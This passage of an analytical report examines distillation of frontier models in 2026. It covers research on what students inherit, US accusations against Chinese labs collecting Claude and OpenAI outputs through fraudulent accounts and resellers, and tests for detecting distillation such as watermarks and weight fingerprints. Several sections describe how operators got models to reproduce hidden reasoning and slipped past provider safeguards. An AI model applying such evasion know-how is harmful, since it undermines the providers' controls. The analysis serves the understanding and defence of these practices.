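| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says they learned from R1's text alone, which fits DeepSeek's description of the training as ordinary fine-tuning. Text is also what an outsider can collect from Claude, so the students give a fair idea of how much full reasoning traces can improve a model of a given size.

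Mathematical reasoning transferred better than science. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the 32-billion-parameter student's base model, scored 26.7% on AIME (mathematics) and 49.0% on GPQA (science). With those scores as the pre-distillation baseline, the student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 in mathematics but only 58% in science. Many GPQA questions require specialist facts as well as reasoning, and R1 has 671 billion parameters to store such facts.

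For small models, distillation can also work better than reinforcement learning. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek found that a distilled model averaged 71.6 points across several benchmarks, while a comparable model trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. The French company Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.7 against 58.9. The benefit appears to depend heavily on the models and the training recipe.

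### Whether the gains spread to other subjects

Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company says this happens because the student model acquires general reasoning ability, which helps with almost any task.

If this is right, filtering out dangerous answers would not be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. But Anthropic did not publish the data behind the finding, name the models it tested, give their scores, or say how much biology or security material it counted as "little". It also has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous. Outsiders can judge only whether the claim fits other experiments.

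Several published results make it plausible that distillation in one subject can improve a student model's performance in some others. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small expert model to train a stronger student on mathematics alone. The student's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, but its score on a test of following instructions barely changed, from 26.3% to 27.0%.

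*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published test in a dangerous field. It found that distillation closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a frontier model in hazardous chemistry, and much less when the training material came from more distant subjects. This is a more limited result than Anthropic's general statement might suggest.

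The closest evidence that general reasoning is enough for hacking is that Kimi K3.1 Pro could still write most of the exploits in Moonshot's test after the company removed explicit security material from its training. But Anthropic says Z.ai collected a rival model's answers to security exercises, which suggests that Z.ai's engineers did not expect general reasoning to be enough.

Distilled models can also be more brittle than their teachers. *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that distillation amplified language models' difficulty with unfamiliar versions of a problem. A student model may solve a problem in the form it has practised but fail when asked to work backwards from the answer. A benchmark close to the training examples would not reveal this weakness.

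### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In pure imitation, the loss is lowest when the student model behaves exactly like the teacher model, so better imitation brings the student closer to the teacher's mistakes as well as its successes. This lends some support to some people's argument that a company that distils can never overtake the company it copies from.

A developer can weaken that limit by discarding wrong answers. Suppose a teacher solves each problem 40% of the time, and the developer asks for eight independent attempts per problem. The chance of at least one correct attempt is 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98%. A student trained only on the correct attempts could then learn to solve problems on the first try more often than its teacher does. Real problems vary in difficulty, and discarding wrong answers doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves.

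Reinforcement learning removes the limit, because it rewards answers for being right, not for resembling the teacher's. R1-Zero improved greatly without any worked examples from a teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mainly give a model a "cold start" and that the large gains come from its own attempts. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so its researcher has some interest in playing down their importance, but R1-Zero is strong evidence for the claim about the large gains.

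The cold start can still matter a great deal, because a few good examples may be enough to produce the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. After the cold start, the developer still has to generate and filter more examples and do extensive reinforcement learning.

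Students have also passed their teachers in experiments with *on-policy distillation*. Here the student writes the answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token along the way. The student then reduces

Σ_a q_a log(q_a / p_a)

at each position, where q_a and p_a are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token a. This penalises the student heavily for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Unlike ordinary distillation, it corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes.

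Basic distillation usually leaves the student behind its teacher. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), it left a 1.7-billion-parameter student well behind a 4-billion-parameter teacher, but an improved version let the student pass the teacher in mathematics. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher, although a student trained with the basic method again fell short.

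*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) helps explain how a student model can solve tasks that its teacher usually fails. On simulated household tasks, two students at their best solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed and more than 93% of those that the teachers usually completed. Early in training, the students corrected their own errors faster than they lost good behaviors that the teachers lacked, but some loss was already visible. In one task, the student's probability of taking a correct action fell from 82% to 58% because the teacher rarely took that action.

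These experiments disprove the general claim, but an outsider cannot repeat them with Claude as the teacher, because they require the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. A Chinese company can use the method with its own models. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that learned from five specialist teachers, each trained in a different field. Training one model on each field in turn tends to damage the skills it learned earlier, whereas a student that learns from all the specialists can combine their strengths. Hugging Face reports that most leading developers adopted some form of this in 2026, usually with teachers no larger than the student.

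An outsider can also collect text from several rival models, though the gain may be small. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained programming agents with different teachers. A student of Qwen3.6 scored 31.7%, the best of the single-teacher results it singled out for comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a student with two Qwen teachers scored 32.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest teacher, at 51.2%, but its student scored only 31.1%. The differences between the students are too small to rank the teachers, but 20 points of DeepSeek's ability clearly failed to transfer. Lambert reports similar trouble in open projects that train reasoning models, where the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected.

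## Evidence from access records and Chinese documents

American companies' records are strong evidence that Chinese developers collected millions of answers from American models. Chinese researchers have also described in their papers how they trained models on such answers. The public evidence on how much this improved the best Chinese models is much weaker, and none of it shows that the Chinese government directed the collection.

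### The accusations in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Yusuf Mahmood later cited the memo in written testimony on distillation to the same committee. Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

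The White House memo followed on 23 April. In it, Kratsios wrote that entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. He wanted companies and government agencies to share information and coordinate their defences, and proposed seeking ways to hold the foreign actors to account, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. The same week, the State Department sent its diplomats a cable about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, GMA Network reported. The department told them to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

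In June, Anthropic wrote a letter accusing Alibaba of distillation involving 28.8 million exchanges, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of distillation in connection with Kimi K3. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which lists the American models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai allegedly used.

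In September, Anthropic published new figures in a report that describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days it covers, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
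| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 30 September, OpenAI described another campaign, which it had first seen in early July, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. In November, OpenAI said it was closing thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

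### What the exchange counts include

The totals in Anthropic's September report are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek made more than three times as many requests a day. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February, though some of that increase could come from better detection.

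The two Alibaba totals probably also differ because they cover different periods. The September figure includes exchanges through the end of July, but Anthropic wrote its letter in June. At the campaign's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the additional 122 million would have taken about six weeks. Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba after the letter. It found two main pools of accounts, and when it banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second. The totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

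Not every exchange produces a new training example. More than 3 million of Z.ai's exchanges took place within ten days in June, and Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to research model design and build practice environments, as well as to collect answers. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its ordinary software development. That breaks Anthropic's rules and helps MiniMax write software, but it doesn't necessarily provide training data.

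The counts can also be too low. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that gets its data this way may never query Claude itself, so its purchases would not appear under its name in Anthropic's records. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that such purchases are harder to stop than direct collection.

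### How providers identify a company

Providers first look for accounts run by the same operator. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic then tried to link such groups of accounts to particular companies, using network addresses, servers and *request metadata*, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says that it used the metadata to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

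Anthropic also compared the activity with outside information. Some other AI companies had seen the same users on their own services, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A match with named employees is better evidence than a shared network address, because Chinese companies hide their requests among other customers'. They send them through resellers, cloud providers and networks of false accounts. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore be right that all three companies took part but attribute some exchanges to the wrong one.

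Ordinary Chinese customers use resellers too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Traffic from a reseller is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of distillation.

High volume does not prove distillation either. If 10,000 programmers each used a coding agent that made 160 requests a day, they would match Alibaba's daily average of 1.6 million exchanges. The content of the requests is stronger evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered. Programmers who only wanted working software would have little reason to do that millions of times.

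DeepSeek's requests in the February disclosure are also hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking guide and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers so it could train its models to steer conversations away from banned subjects.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The accusers also share information with one another, so their agreement is not fully independent. But Anthropic would have to have made a large error or lied to be wrong about all seven companies, so it is very likely that at least several of them had large-scale access to Claude.

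### Keeping the answers and training on them

A provider sees what a customer asks and receives, but usually not what the customer does with the answers. It can tell that a customer kept an answer if the same text appears in a later request. This happened with Z.ai, which sent Claude's recorded reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned for training the GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these cleaning exchanges in ten days.

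The companies manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that providers hide from customers. OpenAI says the operators of the campaign it found did this without breaking its encryption or accessing stored conversations.

Some customers also revealed their training plans by asking Claude to help with them. SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project and to start and monitor training runs. Xiaomi gave Claude its users' conversations with Xiaomi's own models, then used Claude to tidy them, generate new ones and judge the quality of answers. Companies have little reason to prepare text this way unless they intend to train on it.

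The evidence that the collected data went into finished models is less direct. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but has not explained how it knows which versions received the data. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. This timing supports a connection between the campaign and the model but does not prove it on its own.

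MiniMax also set up a reseller through a shell company, according to the September report. The shell company does not disclose its link to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect customers' conversations. That is a reasonable suspicion, but MiniMax could also have wanted the income from reselling.

### Chinese papers, patents and policies

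Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne in November, is valuable because it does not depend on the American companies' records. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment with o1's answers, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.

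In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found that some Chinese companies had developed software to automate distillation, and that specialist workers prepared the training material.

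These papers establish only that Alibaba researchers trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs, as the researchers themselves reported. Those models were small and the researchers published the work openly, whereas the disputed campaigns concern secret training data for leading models. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models but allow exceptions, so a published experiment is not automatically a breach.

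The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that some researchers were developing ways to hide evidence of copying from Western models. This suggests the researchers expected someone to look for copying. The papers are not evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot used these methods.

### Errors and gaps in the advisory

The agencies make more specific claims about finished models than the Chinese papers support, and at least one of those claims is wrong as written. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than six months after both models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, or combined several campaigns in one list. In either case, readers cannot use the list to work out what went into the original V3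 or R1.

The advisory only partly contradicts DeepSeek's statement to *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning, but most of the skills they list are others, including legal work, creative writing, answering questions and using tools.

The agencies repeat the White House's claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only in the last weeks of training. That is possible because post-training comes last, and a small set of good examples can make a difference at that stage.

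Anthropic's September report offers little support for the claim. Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because the model's safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the results. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, not Fable. The government may have other information about K3, but it has not published any that would settle the matter.

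The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for download. A company can run it on its own computers without using false accounts or evading regional restrictions. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they associated with Moonshot's training, whether or not the company broke any rules to use it.

### Whether the answers improved the models

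Anthropic cannot train a second Qwen without Claude's answers and compare the two, so its records do not reveal how much the answers helped.

The agencies nevertheless describe distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development, citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because a company can spend heavily on something that helps only a little, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's technical reports document a great deal of other work. The agencies also state that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, which is plausible, but the statement does not quantify either effect.

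People inside the industry provide better evidence that the answers were useful. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed its work (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot had begun to use Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Another source said that tougher safeguards were partly to blame for a delay to Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5.

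A company is unlikely to look for new teacher models if the old ones had not helped. But the accounts are anonymous, and new American restrictions on renting chips abroad could also have caused delays at Chinese companies. A delay to one model therefore doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the previous one.

According to 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of the same student model either on a strong model's full reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The students trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests. This explains why Chinese companies would work so hard to obtain hidden reasoning, and it agrees with the experiments on summaries described earlier. It does not show how much Kimi or Qwen gained from hidden reasoning, since their developers also had other data and did their own reinforcement learning.

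That distillation improved at least some skills in some Chinese models is therefore likely, whatever its share of their overall progress.

### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, so this is a moderately confident judgement that officials knew about the companies' actions, not that they ordered them.

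Chinese officials knew of the accusation by July 2026 at the latest. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that month. If the companies continued after that, the government at least failed to stop them.

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. A factory that needs a small, cheap model to inspect parts has good reason to distil a larger one, which can also be Chinese. The policy helps to explain why distillation is widespread. The Chinese state may have directed the distillation campaigns against American models, but the public evidence for this is weak.

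### Customers who received Claude's answers

According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers with Claude's replies. Moonshot passed some requests that customers had sent to Kimi on to Claude through false accounts, then returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek did the same for selected customers who used its models through programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode.

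Both companies collected exchanges this way for training, according to Anthropic, although Moonshot may have saved only some of them. Real customers' requests make good training data because they cover the problems people actually have. A shortage of chips could be another motive, since a relayed request uses almost none of the company's own computing power. Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day over the ten days, equal to 12% of its average daily exchanges from May to July. If those days were typical, most of Moonshot's exchanges did not come from relaying.

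The customers probably did not know that their requests were going to Claude. The requests contained passwords, company plans and personal details, and one came from a user who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude's replies to answer them.

Relaying creates a problem for anyone who tests a Chinese model through its developer's website or API. Suppose Kimi solves 50% of a set of tasks by itself, Claude solves 70%, and Moonshot relays one request in five. The expected score is

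0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%.

The tester would credit Kimi with four points that belong to Claude. If the company relayed only difficult programming requests, the error on a programming test could be much larger. A reply that sounds like Claude is also ambiguous, because the Chinese model may have learned Claude's style in training or Claude may have written the reply.

Testers can avoid this by downloading the published weights and running them on their own computers, where no request can reach Anthropic. They can also send the same questions to the company's service and compare the answers, though a difference might only reflect other settings or a newer version. Neither check works for a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

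The finding does not discredit every earlier test. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability in July while Moonshot was hosting it, and Moonshot relayed some requests to Claude at some point between May and July. But nobody has reported that it relayed the institutes' tests. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude would probably have refused many of those in the tests, whereas K3 carried out the attacks.

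### Chinese replies and American interests

The Chinese Embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's April accusations as baseless, GMA Network reported. At the Chengdu meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. That month, Beijing also accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs. In September, China called the allegations groundless and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reported.

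The companies have said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the State Department cable in April, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about its researchers' papers in November. DeepSeek has given the most detailed answers, about V3 and R1, but they concern OpenAI's outputs, not the Claude campaigns of 2026. The companies' silence is not an admission, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to stay quiet.

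The accusers have interests in the dispute. Anthropic competes with Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek for programmers' business, and it supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that fast Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from distilling American models. It added that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for controls. The first argument depends on how much distillation contributed, which Anthropic has not shown. The second is only partly right, because training on answers collected from another model takes far less computing power than pre-training.

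OpenAI's November statement also called on Congress to legislate and tighten export controls, according to 新智元. The government had diplomatic reasons to raise the subject. Axios noted that the April memo came shortly before a trip to Beijing on which President Trump was expected to seek economic concessions. American technology companies do not all agree about the issue, Caixin Global (2026) reported two days after the advisory.

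These interests give more reason to doubt the accusers' claims about the effects of distillation than their claims that it happened. Anthropic gains politically if people think Chinese companies depend on Claude. But it also had to admit that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges despite its defences, which is embarrassing for a company that markets itself on security. The Chinese papers and the people close to Moonshot and Z.ai support the claim that distillation happened, independently of Anthropic.

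American developers also build on Chinese models. American companies have adopted DeepSeek's models because they are cheap and can run on existing hardware without a licence fee, according to *The great AI Irony*. American researchers also use Chinese models as a starting point for training, as in the *s1* experiment with Qwen. Alibaba permits this, having published Qwen's weights for others to use and adapt, while Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid using it to train a competitor.

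## Tests on the models themselves

To test whether one model (the student) learned from another (the teacher), outsiders can question the suspected student, study its style, compare its weights with other models' or look for a hidden mark left by the teacher. In laboratory experiments, some of these tests identify the teacher almost every time. None has shown that a leading Chinese model learned from Claude or ChatGPT, partly because the best tests require the teacher's full reasoning or a secret key. Providers' access records remain stronger evidence than these tests.

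### American models' text on the web

Since 2023, people have posted a lot of text written by American models on the web. A developer that collects web pages will train on some of it without opening an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, as DeepSeek says happened with V3. A model may therefore use ChatGPT's characteristic phrases, or even its name, even if its developer did not deliberately distil ChatGPT.

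A sign of distillation is useful only if it is rarer in innocent models than in distilled ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × (share of distilled models with the sign / share of other models with the sign).

Suppose an investigator thinks a model is as likely to have been distilled as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. If a sign of distillation appears in 60% of distilled models and 30% of others, finding it raises the odds only to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If it appeared in just 1% of other models, the odds would rise to 60 to 1.

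A second sign of the same strength would double the odds again, to 4 to 1, only if the two signs were independent. A model that calls itself ChatGPT and writes like ChatGPT may have learned both from the same web pages, in which case the second sign adds little.

### Models that give a rival's name

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They used a program that repeatedly rewrote 50 initial prompts to find versions that made a model contradict the facts about itself. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another company's model in 25% of attempts. The figure fell to 7% when the researchers counted only replies to prompts without identity-related words, so the prompts may have suggested many of the wrong answers.

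American models make the same mistake. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 29% of attempts, more often than any Qwen base model in the study, probably because of web text in its pre-training data. Post-training can remove the sign, as with Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate was 21% before post-training and zero afterwards.

A model that correctly names its developer may still have been trained on another company's model. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on GPT's outputs, yet Phi-4 mostly replied that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI.

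About a third of the false identities that Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Max gave were Claude, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mainly named GPT. The Qwen-Max result is harder to dismiss because Claude's answers were probably much rarer on the web than ChatGPT's, so a model not deliberately trained on them was less likely to learn the name by accident. But Lee and colleagues did not measure how much less likely. When models were tested through their developers' services in 2026, some answers naming Claude may have come from Claude itself, because Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to it.

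### Style and similarity

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier correctly identified which model wrote new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It still scored 89% when the researchers shuffled the words, so a large part of a model's style lies in its vocabulary. Versions of the classifier trained on answers that another model had translated into Chinese scored 92%.

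Models trained on another model's outputs pick up its style. Before researchers trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier could tell their answers apart 96.5% of the time. Afterward, accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Such a classifier can't reliably identify which model another one learned from, because it has to choose one of the models it knows, even if none of them is the right answer. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. It did the same with most of Claude's and Gemini's answers when those models were left out. A version that included Phi-4 attributed 76% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4. Microsoft announced Phi-4 only weeks before DeepSeek released V3, so V3 can hardly have learned from it. More probably, both models had picked up a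 good deal of ChatGPT's style.

Similarity scores have a related weakness because they partly measure ability. Two strong models will often solve a problem in the same way, while a weaker model trained on a stronger one's answers makes mistakes that the stronger one does not. Lee and colleagues had a model rate how alike two answers were, from 1 to 5. Compared with a version of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and an earlier GPT-4o 4.24. But on mathematics problems, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3.77 against R1, while R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, which it may never have learned from.

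### Comparison with an earlier version

A more promising method looks for what changed between two models from the same developer. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the suspect predicts each one. They then subtract how well an earlier model from the same family predicts it:

score = L(earlier model) − L(suspect).

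L is the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The subtraction corrects for answers that are easy for any model to predict. The likely teacher is the one whose answers have the highest average score. An outsider can run this test on any open-weight model.

In experiments with 19 small student models, the method picked the right teacher out of four every time. It also picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven of the tested public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Using the suspect's own predictions without the subtraction did no better than guessing on average.

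These results depend on the teacher's reasoning traces. Using only R1's final answers, the method identified none of R1's students. Anthropic and OpenAI hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the test is weakest on the teachers in the current dispute.

Establishing whether a model was distilled at all is also harder than picking its teacher from a list known to contain it. Rawat and colleagues tested this by removing the true teacher from the list in half the trials. When they set the threshold for an accusation using other students of the same teacher, it gave the right answer in 83% of trials, and their full test made no false accusations. When they set it without any of that teacher's students, accuracy fell to 61%. The full test then correctly detected 13 of the 19 students when their teacher was on the list, but wrongly named a teacher for 5 of the 19 when it was not. A positive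 result in those conditions would raise even odds to 13 to 5, or 2.6 to 1, which is not much better than the weak sign in the example above.

The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on disputed models:

- **QwQ-32B:** For this Alibaba model, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the best match. R1 came out between QwQ-32B and the earlier version used for comparison, so Alibaba may well have trained on R1's openly available reasoning.
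- **DeepSeek-R1:** The closest matches included OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 also shared o1's habit of using unusual characters, but the measured effect was about 13 times as large as in any of the models that the researchers had deliberately trained on o1. Something else probably contributed. The comparison model was an early DeepSeek model, so the score includes everything DeepSeek had changed since, including its web data.
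- **GPT-OSS-120B:** The best matches for this OpenAI model were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. Taken at face value, the test accuses OpenAI of copying Chinese companies. The researchers think all three models may show the influence of o1, and they had no suitable earlier OpenAI model to use for comparison.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some practice models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group a suspect model resembles. Their test caught every distilled suspect with the false-alarm rate set at 2%, but they tried only one teacher and one kind of small student.

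### Comparison of weights

Comparing weights can reveal that a developer built its model on another company's open model, but not that it distilled a closed one, because a model distilled that way learns from the closed model's text and inherits none of its parameters. Even Anthropic, which has Claude's weights, could not detect distillation by comparing them with Kimi's.

The best-known case involves two Chinese companies. In July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the parameter values vary in four parts of each layer's attention mechanism, giving four curves for each model from the first layer to the last. It then calculated how closely two models' curves matched, with 1 meaning an identical shape.

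Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the study's twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models openly built from others kept nearly the same curves as the originals, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design to a mixture of experts. HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the same kind of conversion.

Huawei denied building Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It acknowledged using other open-source code, Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025), but reused code does not show that Huawei also reused Qwen's weights.

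The correlation makes reuse a serious possibility but doesn't prove it. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often independently trained models of similar design would match this closely. Some Qwen models reached 0.9 with one another, but they share a developer, its methods and, in some cases, ancestry.

Later work offers a firmer basis for such comparisons. A model's training starts from random numbers, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that traces of those numbers remain after training. In its experiments on Qwen-style models, a test could link every later version to its starting point, and a match that strong had less than a 1% chance of arising by accident. Other methods can still miss reuse. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning made some models clearly less similar to their originals on two common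 measures.

### Watermarks

A provider can watermark its model's text before anyone copies it. Claude often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices follow the pattern it produces.

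A student trained on enough of this text picks up a faint preference for the same choices. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, look for that preference in four steps:

1. They ask the suspect 1,900 questions in one subject.
2. They have the teacher answer similar questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
3. For each set of answers, they calculate how training on it would change a small model, and remove the changes that unmarked text would also cause.
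4. They rank the 1,000 keys by how closely these changes match those from the suspect's answers.

By chance, the real key should rank first in only one of every thousand tests. Among 1,200 small student models, the method detected 79% at that false-alarm rate when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An older method that counts the favoured tokens directly detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. A sign found in 79% of distilled models and 0.1% of others would raise even odds of distillation to 790 to 1, far higher than any test of style could.

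That figure is for a tester who knows which subject the developer copied. The student models in the next table all learned from mathematical reasoning. The table shows detection of the one-token watermark at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Questions used in the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| The same mathematics collection | 100% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 74% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14% |
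| Programming | 5% |
| General conversation | 1% |

A developer can also dilute the mark. With the three-token watermark, detection was no better than chance when marked text made up 10% or less of the fine-tuning data. Further training on unmarked reasoning examples also hid the mark, but reinforcement learning did not. Because small shares go undetected, a few watermarked pages among trillions of tokens of web text are unlikely to incriminate an innocent developer. It is uncertain how far these results apply to Kimi K3, which has more than 300 times as many parameters as the largest student in the study.

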